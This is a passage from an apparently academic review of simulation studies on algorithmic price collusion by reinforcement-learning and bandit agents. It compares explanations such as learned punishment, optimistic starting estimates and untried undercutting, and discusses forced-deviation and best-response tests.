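In *Less than meets the eye*, Lambin (2024) applies a similar idea to the standard experiment, arguing that the high prices and the punishing responses both arise because sellers experiment simultaneously and their estimates change slowly, and that neither causes the other. If so, sellers may have learned to answer a price cut with a price cut, but the high price would last without that response. Cooperation among memoryless sellers shows that this is possible, but it doesn't establish that the response plays no part in sustaining high prices when sellers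 do have memory.

### Starting estimates that are too high

*The Impact of AI Design on Pricing* (Asker, Fershtman and Pakes, 2023) reports high prices without random exploration. Two sellers offer identical products that cost 2 per unit, and buyers pay up to 10. The cheaper seller serves the whole market, and sellers with equal prices split it. The pricing programs choose among 100 prices and have no memory and a discount factor of zero. In equilibrium both charge either 2.03 or 2.13.

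Each program starts with a random estimate, between 10 and 20, of what each price will earn. No price can earn more than 8, so every estimate is too high. Computer scientists call this optimistic initialization, and it makes a program explore even though it always charges the price with the highest estimate. When that price earns less than its estimate, the program lowers the estimate and moves on to another price.

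After 4,600 periods, all 100 simulated pairs had stopped changing their prices. The median price was 8.34 and the lowest was 5.06. At 8.34, each seller earns 3.17. If one seller cut its price one step, to about 8.24, it would win every buyer and earn 6.24.

Neither seller cuts its price, because its estimate for the lower price has already fallen below 3.17. While both programs were working through their lists, the rival was sometimes cheaper, and a price's estimate falls by a tenth in each period when it wins no buyers. About 15 such periods lower an estimate from 15 to below 3.17. The program then stops charging that price, so the estimate is never updated to reflect that the price has become profitable.

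Asker and colleagues also tested programs that update all 100 estimates after every period, using the profit each price would have earned against the rival's actual price. They call this synchronous updating, and they call the usual method, which updates one estimate at a time, asynchronous. With synchronous updating, the estimate for 8.24 rises as soon as the rival charges 8.34. All 100 pairs settled on a price of 2.13 after about 105 periods.

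Synchronous updating requires a program to know the demand formula and see its rival's price. A cruder version uses only the fact that a seller's demand falls as its price rises, which puts bounds on what the untried prices could have earned. Asker and colleagues found that even this lowered prices far more than random experiments did. Adding competitors also lowered prices, and markets with five sellers showed little tendency to settle above the competitive level.

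Patient programs with memory reached prices above the competitive level under synchronous updating, though much lower ones than under asynchronous updating. Asker and colleagues attribute these high prices partly to a threat of lower future profits, as in a trigger strategy. They compare these programs with memoryless ones and conclude that a significant part of the price increase in their experiments is unrelated to punishment.

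### Genuine or spurious

The same error might also have produced the high prices in the standard experiment. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic collusion, genuine and spurious*, replied that the problem came from how Asker and colleagues' programs explored, and that updating one cell at a time was harmless in itself. Their 2023 paper tests this by running the controls that lack memory or patience under both kinds of exploration.

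With random exploration and neutral starting values, both the memoryless and the short-sighted programs priced competitively. The memoryless programs charged about 1.07 against a cost of 1. With optimistic starting values, both settled on prices well above cost. When Calvano and colleagues combined random exploration with optimistic starting values, prices came closer to cost as the share of random exploration grew.

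They also forced price cuts. The patient programs that had explored at random punished the cuts. The optimistic programs did not, whether they had no memory or had memory but were short-sighted (δ near zero). Programs without memory cannot punish a cut because they cannot react to past prices. The short-sighted programs with memory could have responded and didn't, so their high prices had some other cause.

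The two groups disagree about how much random exploration lowers prices. Asker and colleagues let their programs explore for twice as long as the original programs had taken to settle, and found only a limited fall in prices. Calvano and colleagues read those results as support for their view, because more exploration brought prices closer to equilibrium and the programs still started with optimistic estimates.

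Calvano and colleagues are right that the standard experiment doesn't start optimistically. In the two-price game, the highest starting estimate is 5.908, below the 6.75 that cooperating forever is worth. But their comparison tests memoryless programs more thoroughly than programs with memory. With β set to 0.0004, random exploration tries each of a memoryless program's 15 prices about 170 times. If the programs with memory used the same setting, as the paper implies, random exploration alone updated each of their 3,375 cells only about 0.2 times on average, compared with 22 times in the main 2020 experiment.

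### Estimates that rise and fall together

Memoryless learners can collude even when they explore at random. Banchio and Mantegazza (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, studied two Q-learners without memory in a prisoner's dilemma. Each player has 2 dollars and either puts them in a shared pool (cooperates) or keeps them (defects). The pool is multiplied by a factor g, between 1 and 2, and the players split it equally. With g = 1.8, two cooperators earn 3.6 each and two defectors earn 2 each. If only one cooperates, that player earns 1.8 and the defector earns 3.8.

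Defecting is always better in a single round, yet the learners cooperated most of the time when g was high. They moved in irregular cycles:

1. While both cooperate, each occasionally defects at random and earns 3.8, so its estimate for defecting slowly rises.
2. One learner's estimate for defecting overtakes its estimate for cooperating, and it switches. The other now earns 1.8 from cooperating and soon switches too.
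3. Both earn 2, and their estimates for defecting fall quickly.
4. Each still has a high estimate for cooperating, because it has hardly cooperated since the switch. Both return to cooperation at almost the same time.

The cycle depends on how often a learner updates each estimate. At an exploration rate of 0.1, a learner takes its preferred action in 95 percent of rounds and the other action in 5 percent. While both learners prefer to defect, each therefore updates its estimate for defecting 19 times as often as its estimate for cooperating, and the ratio is reversed while both prefer to cooperate.

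Banchio and Mantegazza analyse the cycle by treating the updates as so small and frequent that their randomness averages out. They also assume that both learners start with the same estimates. The next table uses their equations, with g = 1.8, a discount factor of 0.9 and an exploration rate of 0.1, to show the average change per round in each estimate when the learners are indifferent between the two actions. The changes are shown before multiplying by the learning rate.

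| Preferred action of both learners | Estimate for cooperating | Estimate for defecting |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cooperate | +0.0006 | +0.010 |
| Defect | −0.081 | −1.348 |

About 134 rounds of mutual cooperation raise a learner's estimate of the value of defecting by as much as one round of mutual defection lowers it. The learners therefore prefer cooperation 99 percent of the time. Neither finds out how badly cooperation does against a defector, because both switch back to cooperating at the same time.

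This cooperation is possible only if the exploration rate is below 1 − √((2 − g)/g), which is 0.67 for g = 1.8. This threshold does not depend on the discount factor. Below it, the outcome depends on the starting estimates, some of which lead to permanent defection. Banchio and Mantegazza's simulations started with optimistic estimates, and Calvano and colleagues note that learners with neutral starting values or more exploration learn to defect.

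Step 2 and its aftermath would look like a price war to an outsider. One seller undercuts, the other follows, and both later return to the high price. Banchio and Mantegazza argue that the outcomes are indistinguishable from those of a cartel that monitors its members imperfectly. Freezing the policies would reveal the difference, because a frozen program without memory keeps charging the same price whatever its rival does.

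They also prove that the cycles disappear if a learner updates all its estimates at the same rate. Learners in a game with a dominant strategy then learn that strategy. In Asker and colleagues' market, the same reasoning gives a price of 2.03 or 2.13, which agrees with the simulations of synchronous updating.

### Price experiments that coincide

Hansen, Misra and Pai (2021), in *Algorithmic Collusion: Supra-competitive Prices via Independent Algorithms*, studied sellers that do not observe their rivals' prices. Each seller uses a bandit algorithm, a program that learns which of several options gives the highest payoff when it sees only the payoff of the option it chose. The algorithm, UCB (upper confidence bound), scores each price by its average profit plus a bonus that is larger for prices it has tried less often. It then charges the price with the highest score.

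Hansen, Misra and Pai simulated two sellers for two million periods, adding random noise to their profits. Each seller's demand was 0.48 − 0.9 × its own price + 0.6 × its rival's price, and production cost nothing. The competitive price was therefore 0.40 and the joint monopoly price 0.80. Final prices were competitive when the noise was large and statistically indistinguishable from the monopoly price when it was small.

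UCB chooses randomly only to break ties. When there is little noise, two sellers with similar records therefore tend to try the same price at the same time. Final prices were within one cent of each other in 69 percent of the low-noise simulations and 3 percent of the high-noise ones.

When two sellers happen to try the same prices at the same time, each mistakes the effect of a joint price increase for the effect of its own. If the rival stays at 0.40, a seller's demand is 0.72 − 0.9 × its price, and its best price is 0.40. If the rival always happens to charge the same price, the seller's demand appears to be 0.48 − 0.3 × its price. Buyers then seem only a third as sensitive to its price, and the best price appears to be 0.80.

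Two further tests support this explanation. When the sellers instead picked a random price 1 percent of the time and otherwise charged the one with the highest average profit, prices were competitive at every noise level. When one seller used UCB and the other copied its price immediately, prices reached the monopoly level at every noise level.

Bichler and colleagues find that this kind of failure is an exception among bandit algorithms. They prove that mean-based algorithms reach the competitive price or one close to it in several standard pricing games. These algorithms almost never choose an option whose average payoff so far is clearly worse than another's. In their experiments, most other bandit algorithms also priced competitively. UCB kept prices high only when every seller used the same version, and the effect was much weaker with more than three sellers. When sellers used different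 algorithms, prices quickly became competitive.

### When nobody has tried undercutting

The same high price can rest on a threat in one pair of programs and on ignorance in another. Chica, Guo and Lerman (2026), in *Learning to Charge More*, give exact conditions for each. They consider Q-learners that remember one period and stop exploring at a fixed time. The sellers charge a given high price forever after that time if two conditions hold for each of them:

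- The high price has the highest estimate, both in the state the sellers are in when exploration stops and in the state where all of them have just charged the high price.
- In the second of those states, no other price has an estimate above the value of earning the high-price profit forever.

Both conditions concern the programs' value estimates, and neither requires undercutting to actually be unprofitable. In the two-price game, for example, a seller that never tries the low price in the second state automatically meets the second condition, because its starting estimate for that price is below the value of cooperating forever.

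How the sellers would respond to a price cut depends on the rest of the table. If the high price has the highest estimate in every state, they charge it whatever happens, which Chica and colleagues call naive collusion. If the competitive price has the highest estimate in every state except the one where all charged the high price, the sellers are playing grim trigger. Prices are identical in both cases, but grim trigger is an equilibrium if the sellers are patient enough. Naive collusion is an equilibrium only if charging the high price would also be an equilibrium if the sellers met just once.

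Chica and colleagues also prove that sellers who explore by softmax can lock in a high price even when all their estimates start at zero, which gives high prices no head start. With some probability, every seller charges the same high price throughout the exploration phase, so none ever learns what undercutting would earn. The probability guaranteed by the proof is at most 1 in 50,625 for two sellers with 15 prices. The true probability could be much higher, since other sequences of prices can also end in lock-in. The same argument applies to the competitive price, so the theorem shows that chance can select the outcome, but not how often that outcome is a high price.

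When a seller has explored long enough to try undercutting many times, its low estimate of undercutting's value, the second condition, may reflect how its rival has learned to respond. Chica and colleagues therefore distinguish prices that last because of learned punishment from prices that last because the sellers never tried a cut.

### Optimizing sellers without threats

Every mechanism described so far requires at least one seller to miss a profitable opportunity. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) shows that high prices can arise without threats or missed opportunities. One seller commits to a no-regret algorithm, which in the long run earns about as much as the best single price would have earned. The other seller then chooses its pricing policy, knowing how the algorithm will adapt.

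Prices can be high even when the second seller never responds to the algorithm. If the second seller always charges 1.63 in the logit market of the standard experiment, the algorithm learns to charge about 1.54, its best reply. The fixed-price seller earns 0.237 and the algorithm 0.291, both more than the competitive profit of 0.223. If the fixed-price seller cut its price to 1.47, the algorithm would lower its price too, and the fixed-price seller would earn less. This would not be punishment, because the algorithm would only be playing its best reply to the new price.

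Arunachaleswaran and colleagues prove that in their model this arrangement leads to prices close to the monopoly level. They also construct a pair of strategies that contain no explicit threats, form an equilibrium in the choice of algorithms, and keep prices near that level. This undermines the division of high prices into genuine collusion, sustained by punishment, and spurious collusion, caused by a failure to optimize.

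### Noise in a financial market

Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, found both punishment and learning errors in one simulated market. Their reinforcement learners are speculators who know something about an asset's value. Trading aggressively on that knowledge moves the price and reduces everyone's profit, so the speculators gain if they all trade less aggressively.

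When other investors' random trades add little noise, the price reveals whether someone has traded too aggressively. The learners then acquire price-trigger strategies, which respond to an unusual price with a spell of aggressive trading. When noise is high, the price is too unreliable for this, but profits can still stay above the competitive level. An aggressive trade sometimes loses money through bad luck, and a learner that then stops making such trades never gets the experience that would correct its estimate of their value. All the learners share this bias, so they all trade cautiously.

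Noise has the opposite effect on Hansen, Misra and Pai's bandits. It disrupts their matching experiments and so lowers prices. It is therefore hard to tell why prices are high in a noisy market without knowing how the sellers learn.

### Changing memory, patience and exploration

The mechanisms predict different results when an experimenter retrains the programs with one feature changed.

| Cause of high prices | Without memory | With δ = 0 | With more random exploration |
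| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Learned punishment | Prices fall | Prices fall | Prices can stay high, unless heavy exploration is permanent |
| Optimistic starting estimates | Prices stay high | Prices stay high | Prices fall |
| Estimates that move together | Prices stay high | Prices stay high | Prices fall once exploration passes a threshold |
| Joint experiments under softmax | Prices stay high | Prices stay high | A fixed exploration rate usually brings competition |
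| Matching UCB experiments | Prices stay high | Prices stay high | Prices fall |
| Undercutting never tried | Prices may fall, because a smaller table is easier to explore | Prices stay high until a seller tries the cut often enough | Prices fall |

Prices fell when Calvano and colleagues removed memory or patience. This counts against optimistic estimates as an explanation for high prices, and against any mechanism that works equally well without memory. It is weaker evidence against untried undercutting, because removing memory also shrinks the table. The programs then lose the ability to punish, but they are also much more likely to discover every profitable price cut.

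Varying the amount of exploration is a better way to tell those two explanations apart. If prices were high only because the sellers hadn't tried cutting them, more exploration should lower them. In Calvano and colleagues' three-seller market, the profit gain rose with more exploration. But they also lowered the learning rate, so the result favours the punishment explanation without establishing that punishment kept prices high.

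## What a forced deviation shows

Calvano and colleagues forced one seller to cut its price, and the rival nearly always responded by cutting its own. This supports the first premise of the punishment argument, that the response depends on a departure from the settled path. But a seller can depart from that path in ways other than undercutting. If the rival responds the same way to every disturbance, its response may have little to do with undercutting.

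### Setting up the test

Experimenters freeze both programs' policies before they force a price, because otherwise the programs would update their tables in response and change the behaviour under test. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso let each pair settle, force one price for a single period, and record both prices from 5 periods before the forced price to 40 periods after it. They repeat this 10 times per pair from random starting prices.

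The rival responded to a price cut of any size from 1.78 by charging about 1.54. Calvano and colleagues report in their appendix that the punishment lasted between 5.6 and 5.9 periods on average, whatever the size of the cut. A seller maximizing only its current profit would have charged between 1.45 and 1.59, depending on how low the other had gone, whereas a seller following a trigger rule responds in full to any departure.

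A one-period shock shows only how a pair recovers. Den Boer and colleagues also ask for tests of permanent price cuts and increases. These tests are easy to interpret when policies are frozen. If one seller's price never changes, the other's choice depends only on its own last price, so it has just 15 possible states and soon settles into a pattern. That pattern shows whether the second seller keeps its price low for as long as it is undercut, or, in the test of a price increase, whether it follows its rival to a higher price.

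About 40 percent of pairs settle into price cycles, which complicate the test. If a pair alternates between 1.85 and 1.70, a forced cut just before the low period would seem to cause a drop of 0.15 that would have happened anyway. Calvano and colleagues average over every point of the cycle, and they leave cycling pairs out when they plot how much the responses vary. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso count a cycling pair as recovered when it returns to the same cycle.

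### Forcing a price up

Epivent and Lambin (2024), in *On algorithmic collusion and reward–punishment schemes*, found that forced price increases also set off aggressive price wars. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso repeated the test in 2026 by raising one seller's price to the monopoly level for one period. The rival's price fell in 960 of 1,024 pairs, from 1.78 to about 1.51, and both prices then returned to their earlier levels. Some of the 64 exceptions may be pairs that were already charging about 1.93, so the forced increase barely changed the price.

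A price increase is an odd thing to punish. If both sellers charge 1.78 and one raises its price to 1.93, that seller's profit for the period falls from 0.32 to 0.26 under the demand formula, while its rival's rises to 0.40.

Punishing such price increases can be consistent with rational collusion, although Pai, Ramaswamy and Victoria (2025), in *A Critique of Reinforcement-Learning Approaches to Collusion in Oligopoly*, call them invitations to collude and conclude otherwise. Grim trigger punishes price increases too, and a seller loses nothing by threatening to punish a move that nobody wants to make. Epivent and Lambin themselves describe the behaviour as admissible in equilibrium, and Lopes de Moraes and De Losso agree that a response to a price increase doesn't by itself refute punishment.

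The finding rules out two benign explanations. A program that matched its rival's price would have raised its own, and one that re-optimized for the current period would have charged about 1.66 against a rival at 1.93, well above the 1.51 that the agents charged. The finding also shows that the agents don't respond only to undercutting.

The rival's price fell slightly lower after a cut (to about 1.47) than after an increase (to about 1.51), and Calvano and colleagues had noted in 2020 that punishment was less harsh for upward deviations. So Lopes de Moraes and De Losso overstate slightly when they write that nothing in the response encodes the direction of the shock.

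Epivent and Lambin also found that some of their programs settled on outcomes worse for the sellers than one-shot competition and penalized departures from those too, which is harder to explain as a scheme for protecting profits. According to Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, this happened on a price grid shifted below the competitive level, where the agents punished price increases towards that level. Repeated-game theory allows such equilibria, but this result suggests that these programs learn to penalize departures from whatever path they settle on, profitable or not.

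### The same pattern from sellers that do not collude

In Den Boer and colleagues' one-sided pair of rules for the two-price game, seller 2 can undercut forever without a response, so the pair is not a collusive equilibrium. It still produces the whole pattern when an experimenter forces seller 1 to cut its price. Both prices fall and then recover, and the cut loses money.

An experimenter who forced seller 2 to cut its price instead would see the problem at once, because both sellers would charge the high price again in the next period. The experimenter could learn nothing from recovery alone, because all four states lead back to high prices, as they also do under win-stay, lose-shift.

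Den Boer and colleagues also objected to how Calvano and colleagues presented their evidence. An average can show a fall and a recovery even if many individual pairs do something else, and the 2020 paper never defined a reward-punishment scheme precisely enough for anyone to count how many sessions had one. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso's pair-by-pair counts address the objection about averages, since nearly every pair showed both the fall and the recovery. But den Boer and colleagues' example shows that this pattern can arise without an equilibrium.

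### Why prices come back

When both policies are frozen, each of the 225 states always leads to the same next state, so prices eventually settle into a cycle, which may be a single repeated pair. There can be several cycles, each with its own basin of attraction, the set of states that lead to it. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso followed all 225 states for every trained pair and found that in 914 of the 1,024 pairs, every state led to the same cycle. In those pairs, prices return to that cycle after any shock, whether a cut or an increase. Across all 1,024 pairs, the largest basin covered 99.3 percent of states on average.

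Calvano and colleagues reported a similar result in 2020. In 92 percent of their sessions, the algorithms returned to their settled prices from every state. In nearly 98 percent, according to their appendix, at most three states failed to lead back. The median return took five periods, and most routes passed through a handful of states.

Calvano and colleagues interpret this map as showing that the agents have learned to restart cooperation after almost any disruption. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso disagree, arguing that a pair with no other state to settle into will return whatever happened to it, so its return doesn't show that the agents follow a rule that enforces a path.

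Each is partly right. Recovery would follow any shock, so seeing it after a price cut adds no evidence of punishment. But a single basin of attraction doesn't count against punishment either. The price-war rule for the 15-price grid described under "Memory and discounting" is an equilibrium from every state, so it is a punishment strategy by the strictest definition, yet all 225 states lead back to 1.93 within three periods. Under this rule, a price increase starts the same war as a cut.

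With a single cycle, prices end up in the same cycle after an undercut or a price increase, but they can take different paths to it. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also argue that what follows the two deviations cannot differ, which is wrong about the paths. Suppose the price-war rule also had both sellers charge 1.93 whenever both had charged 1.93 or more. A price increase would then lead straight back to 1.93, while a cut would still start a war, and the map would still have only one cycle. The single basin therefore does not explain the response to price increases, which is a separate finding.

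### Whether overshooting helps

It is still unexplained why prices fall so low on the way back. Calvano and colleagues argued that a system punishing a deviation would overshoot its resting point, while one drifting back would not. The upward shock weakens that argument, because when one agent's price is forced up, its rival's price falls far below where it began. If overshooting were a sign of retaliation, the rival would be retaliating against an agent that had just given it extra profit.

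The shape of the policies could explain overshooting more simply. When Calvano and colleagues averaged the policies of sessions that had settled on the same pair of prices, they found a spike at that pair, much lower prices elsewhere and no other recognizable pattern. Under such a policy, any deviation from that pair leads both sellers to charge low prices, so overshooting follows automatically. A trigger strategy has the same shape, so we cannot tell from overshooting whether the sellers are punishing a deviation or the low prices are an accident of learning.

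Those low entries must come from experience during training, because an agent that had learned nothing about a state would charge 1.58 in it, more than the average responses of 1.54 and 1.51. But the agent could have had that experience while the rival was still pricing competitively or partly at random, before there was any cooperation to protect.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso looked for structure in these entries by comparing each agent's response to its rival's last price with the response that would maximize current profit. The rank correlation averaged only 0.18 and ranged from −0.70 to 0.84 across agents. They take this as evidence that the policies contain no logic that could support a threat. The average is weak evidence for that, because even a perfect trigger rule, such as one that holds 1.78 and charges one low price after anything else, would have a correlation of about 0.1. The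 wide range is stronger evidence, because it shows how irregular the learned responses are.

### Comparison with random tables

Any pair of frozen tables must end in some cycle, so some recovery is guaranteed. To find out how much, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso ran the same test on 1,024 pairs of tables that contained no learned strategy, only random numbers from the same range as the trained tables' values.

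| | Trained pairs | Random pairs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trials in which the pair returned exactly | 99.2% | 70.4% |
| Average periods until return | 5.1 | 14.1 |
| Average number of cycles in the map | 1.13 | 3.39 |
| Share of states in the largest basin | 99.3% | 77.5% |
| Returns to a collusion index above 0.3 | 94.2% | 68.2% |

The random pairs behave as random maps should. For a random map on 225 states, the standard formulas give about 3.3 cycles, a largest basin containing about 76 percent of the states, and a two-in-three chance that two randomly chosen states share a basin. Pairs therefore often recover without any training, and a single recovery is only 1.4 times as likely in a trained pair as in one with random tables.

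The high prices of the random pairs are also to be expected, because most of the grid lies above the competitive level. Sellers choosing from it at random charge 1.70 on average, which is a collusion index of 0.5.

Even so, training turned a map with several basins into one that nearly always has a single basin. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso say that training contributes speed and placement. The difference in speed is partly a matter of definition, because a pair has to wait for its cycle to come round to exactly the price it started from, and cycles in a random map of this size last about nine periods on average.

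The fall in price distinguishes trained pairs from random ones more clearly than the recovery does. The next price in a random table is equally likely to be any of the 15, so a random rival would respond to a cut with a lower price only about half the time. Trained rivals did so in 99 percent of pairs. However, not all trained agents respond this way. In *Impact of Price Inflation on Algorithmic Collusion Through Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Tinoco, Abeliuk and Ruiz del Solar (2025) trained neural-network sellers in a market with inflation, and those sellers kept profits high without developing a robust punishment. A forced cut can therefore fail to show punishment, so the consistent fall in the standard experiment is worth explaining.

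### Rules known to punish

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso built two rules by hand, one forgiving and one grim, that punish by design and so serve the opposite purpose to the random tables. In their plots, the rules' low prices formed clean bands below a threshold, while the learned policies looked like scattered noise.

The next table shows what would happen if each hand-built rule played against a copy of itself and an experimenter forced one seller's price below the threshold for one period. It also includes the price-war rule and the trained and random pairs.

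| Pair | Rival's price falls after a cut | Rival's price falls after an increase | Earlier path returns |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two forgiving rules | Yes | No | No, the sellers take turns charging low |
| Two grim rules | Yes | No | No, both stay low |
| Two price-war rules | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Random pairs | About half the time | About half the time | In 70% of trials |
| Trained pairs | In 99% of pairs | In 94% of pairs | In 99% of trials |

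A test that required prices to recover would reject both hand-built rules, which undoubtedly punish, and accept most random pairs. The trained pairs behave most like the price-war rule, so punishment remains a possible explanation. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso are right that the price pattern doesn't identify a mechanism, but neither the upward shock nor the single basin rules out punishment. Determining whether it is present requires calculating whether departing from the path would be profitable.

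### The controls a test needs

A forced-deviation test can still establish that a response depends on a departure, provided that it includes several controls:

- **An undisturbed copy.** The experimenter runs the same pair from the same point of its cycle without the shock. Only the difference between the two runs counts as a response.
- **Both sellers and both directions.** Forcing each seller in turn exposes one-sided pairs like den Boer and colleagues' example. Forcing prices up as well as down shows whether the response is specific to undercutting.
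- **A count of individual pairs.** The experimenter defines the pattern in advance and reports how many pairs show it.
- **A map of every state.** If all states lead to the same path, recovery cannot count as evidence.
- **Separate responses.** Courthoud found programs that punish themselves whatever the rival does. Holding the deviator at its old price after the shock shows what the rival's response does on its own.
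- **Tables with known contents.** Hand-built punishing rules show whether the test can detect punishment, and random tables show how often it reports a pattern by chance.

Shuffled tables would be a better comparison than random ones. The experimenter would keep a trained pair's entries for its settled path and randomly rearrange all the others. This would preserve the spike and the low prices around it but break any link between a particular departure and the response to it. If the shuffled pair still responded to a price cut with an equally deep and costly fall, then low prices almost everywhere off the path would be enough to produce the pattern.

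## Whether a better deviation would pay

A forced price cut tests only one kind of departure, in which an agent cuts its price once and then returns to its learned rule. The second premise of the punishment argument, that departing is unprofitable, must also hold for plans that last many periods and use several prices. With 15 prices there are far too many plans to test one at a time, but a computer can compute exactly which plan is most profitable against a frozen policy.

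### Solving the game against a frozen policy

The last pair of prices determines what a frozen rival will charge next. An agent facing it therefore has a one-agent decision problem with 225 states. In each state it chooses one of 15 prices, earns the profit that the demand formula gives, and moves to the state made up of the two new prices. If σ(s) is the rival's price in state s, the largest discounted profit the agent can earn from that state on is

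V(s) = max over p of [ π(p, σ(s)) + δ × V(p, σ(s)) ].

This is a Bellman equation, which a computer can solve by starting with any guess for the 225 values and repeatedly applying the right-hand side. At δ = 0.95, each pass shrinks the largest error by at least 5 percent, so a few hundred passes are enough. The solution gives the agent's best price in every state, accounting for all of the rival's later responses.

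The best-response gain compares this optimum with what the agent earns by following its learned policy from the settled prices:

best-response gain = (optimal value − learned value) / learned value.

If the gain is zero for both agents, neither can profit from any plan that leaves the path. If they also charge a price that would be worth undercutting against a rival that never reacted, something in the rival's policy must be deterring the cut. A zero gain at a high price would therefore be strong evidence for the second premise.

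### A cut that loses and a plan that pays

In a game with three prices, a pair of learners can pass the forced-cut test even when a different deviation would be profitable. The prices are H = 1.925, M = 1.70 and L = 1.473, and the discount factor δ is 0.95. The table lists the relevant states.

| Last prices (seller 1, seller 2) | Seller 1's learned rule | Seller 2's frozen rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
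| H, H | H | H |
| M, H | L | M |
| L, H | L | L |
| L, M | L | L |
| L, L | H | H |
| M, M | H | H |

Both sellers have settled on H. The next table shows seller 1's profit under four plans. The last column gives the change in its total discounted profit.

| Seller 1's plan | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 | Afterwards | Change in total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Keep charging H | 0.3375 | 0.3375 | 0.3375 | 0.3375 | 0 |
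| Cut to M once, then follow the learned rule | 0.4099 | 0.3102 | 0.2229 | 0.3375 | −0.057 |
| Cut to L once, then follow the learned rule | 0.3679 | 0.2229 | 0.3375 | 0.3375 | −0.078 |
| Charge M forever | 0.4099 | 0.3042 | 0.4099 | 0.3042 and 0.4099 in turn | +0.418 |

Either single cut starts a price war and loses money. Charging M forever raises the total from 6.750 to 7.168, a best-response gain of about 6 percent, because seller 2 matches the price once and then goes back to H, where seller 1 undercuts it again. No other plan earns more, whatever seller 2 does in the three states that the table omits.

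A longer forced deviation might not expose the problem. If an experimenter held seller 1 at L, the seller would earn 0.3679 and 0.2229 in turn, which is worse than staying at H. The test has to search over prices as well as the length of the deviation.

The profitable change is in the state M, H, which seller 1 reaches only by first making a price cut that loses it 0.057. Under its learned rule, it then charges L. If it charged M instead and followed the rule afterwards, it would gain 0.103, more than it lost on the cut. By a standard result in dynamic programming, if changing a single price doesn't pay in *any* state, changing several doesn't pay either. Checking only the states on the settled path isn't enough to establish this, because a losing first change can lead to a state where a second change more than makes up for the loss.

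Seller 1's profitable plan depends on one entry in seller 2's rule, the price seller 2 charges after M, M. If that price were L, seller 1's best plan would be to stay at H. The forced-cut results would not change, because neither cut leads to M, M.

### A gain of 0.2 percent or 17.5 percent

Calvano and colleagues found that both policies were best replies on path in 50.5 percent of sessions in their main experiment. For the remaining agents, they calculated the percentage of profit forgone, which they call the Q-loss. It averaged 0.2 percent on path and 1.8 percent over all states. At the worst combination of learning rate and exploration speed, the on-path average was at most 1.2 percent. They concluded that trained programs leave "very little scope for exploiting the algorithms", however smart the opponent.

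Lopes de Moraes and De Losso solved the 225-state problem for each of their 2,048 agents and found a mean best-response gain of 17.5 percent, with a median of 16.2 percent and a maximum of 93.7 percent. Only 124 agents were playing an exact best response, and both agents were doing so in only one of the 1,024 pairs. In these same pairs, a one-period cut was not profitable 92 percent of the time. In the five pairs trained to the original stopping rule, the mean gain was 10.4 percent.

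The 17.5 percent gain is larger than weak punishment alone could produce. In these pairs, the best one-period price cut raised the deviator's immediate profit by 0.035 on average, or about 11 percent. An agent that undercut a rival that never responded would gain only that much, even if it did so every period. To gain more, it must sometimes get the rival to charge a higher price than before the deviation. So in some pairs the optimal plan must also exploit irregular entries in the rival's table, by steering the rival into states where it happens to charge a high price. The gain shows that these policies are far from mutual best replies, but it overstates how poorly they deter ordinary undercutting.

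### What Q-loss measures

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso suggest the two results are compatible. As they read the 2020 procedure, the Q-loss is the most an agent could gain by changing one price on the settled path and then following its own learned rule. In the three-price game this gain is zero, although the best-response gain is 6 percent.

The original wording supports both readings. Calvano and colleagues write that fixing the rival's strategy produces "a system of linear equations". The Bellman equation is not linear, because it contains a maximum. It becomes linear if the agent's own later prices are fixed too, which supports the one-step reading. But they also describe the strategies they obtain as best responses. In their online appendix, they define the Q-loss as the difference between the highest payoff from a best response and the payoff from the learned strategy, which would make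 it almost the same as the best-response gain.

A third calculation lies between these two. It compares two prices within a "true" Q-table, which usually means one that assumes optimal play from the next period on. The difference is the loss from following the learned rule for one more period before switching to the optimal plan. The three calculations give very different answers in the three-price game.

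| Calculation | Values compared | Loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One changed price, then the learned rule | 6.693 against 6.750 | None, since the change does not pay |
| One period's delay in adopting the optimal plan | 7.168 against 7.147 | 0.3% |
| The optimal plan against the learned rule forever | 7.168 against 6.750 | 6% |

When prices are constant, a one-period delay costs exactly 1 − δ, or one twentieth, of the full difference. A delay cost of 0.2 percent would therefore correspond to a full difference of about 4 percent.

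The reported figures make the full comparison very unlikely. The on-path Q-loss had a standard deviation of only 0.4 percent across sessions. If it measured the same thing as the best-response gain, five similarly trained pairs would almost never average 10.4 percent. The delay cost fits the size of the numbers better, but it doesn't fit how often the agents reached equilibrium. It is zero only when the agent has no profitable plan, so half of the original sessions would have to be true on-path equilibria. In the later experiment, only one pair in 1,024 was. Differences in training might explain some of that gap, but hardly all of it.

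The one-step reading fits both, and it roughly predicts how often the 2020 study found equilibrium. When both sellers had settled on 1.78, each of the nine possible cuts was unprofitable in 96 to 99 percent of cases. If profitable cuts were independent, about 65 percent of such pairs would have no profitable cut for either seller. Among sessions with a common constant price, the study reported mutual best replies in 69 percent. Profitable cuts are probably not independent, so this is only rough support.

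Under the one-step reading, the Q-loss of 1.8 percent over all states matters more than the 0.2 percent on path. In the three-price game, the profitable change in the state M, H is worth 1.6 percent of that state's value, and seller 1 gains 6 percent by making it every other period. An agent that collected 1.8 percent in every period would gain up to 36 percent in total, so a small Q-loss in each state is consistent with the much larger best-response gains.

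Reading the source code can settle what the Q-loss measures. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) published the code for the experiments in *Data and Code for* "Artificial intelligence, algorithmic pricing and collusion". In *Tacit Algorithmic Collusion*, Schildknecht (2026) translated the original Fortran into openly available Python and reproduced both the profit gains of 70 to 90 percent and the price wars.

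### What a larger replication would settle

Five pairs show that large gains from deviating can remain when training stops under the original rule, but they are too few to estimate how often a pair has no such gain. A replication could train about a thousand pairs under that rule and calculate all three quantities for each, which would take little compute compared with the training.

If about half of the pairs had a best-response gain of zero, the 2020 conclusion would hold, and the larger gains in the main 2026 population would probably come from its fixed training length or its restarts from random prices. If about half passed the one-step check but almost none had a zero gain, the two studies would have measured different things, and the claim that a smart opponent could hardly exploit the programs would be wrong.

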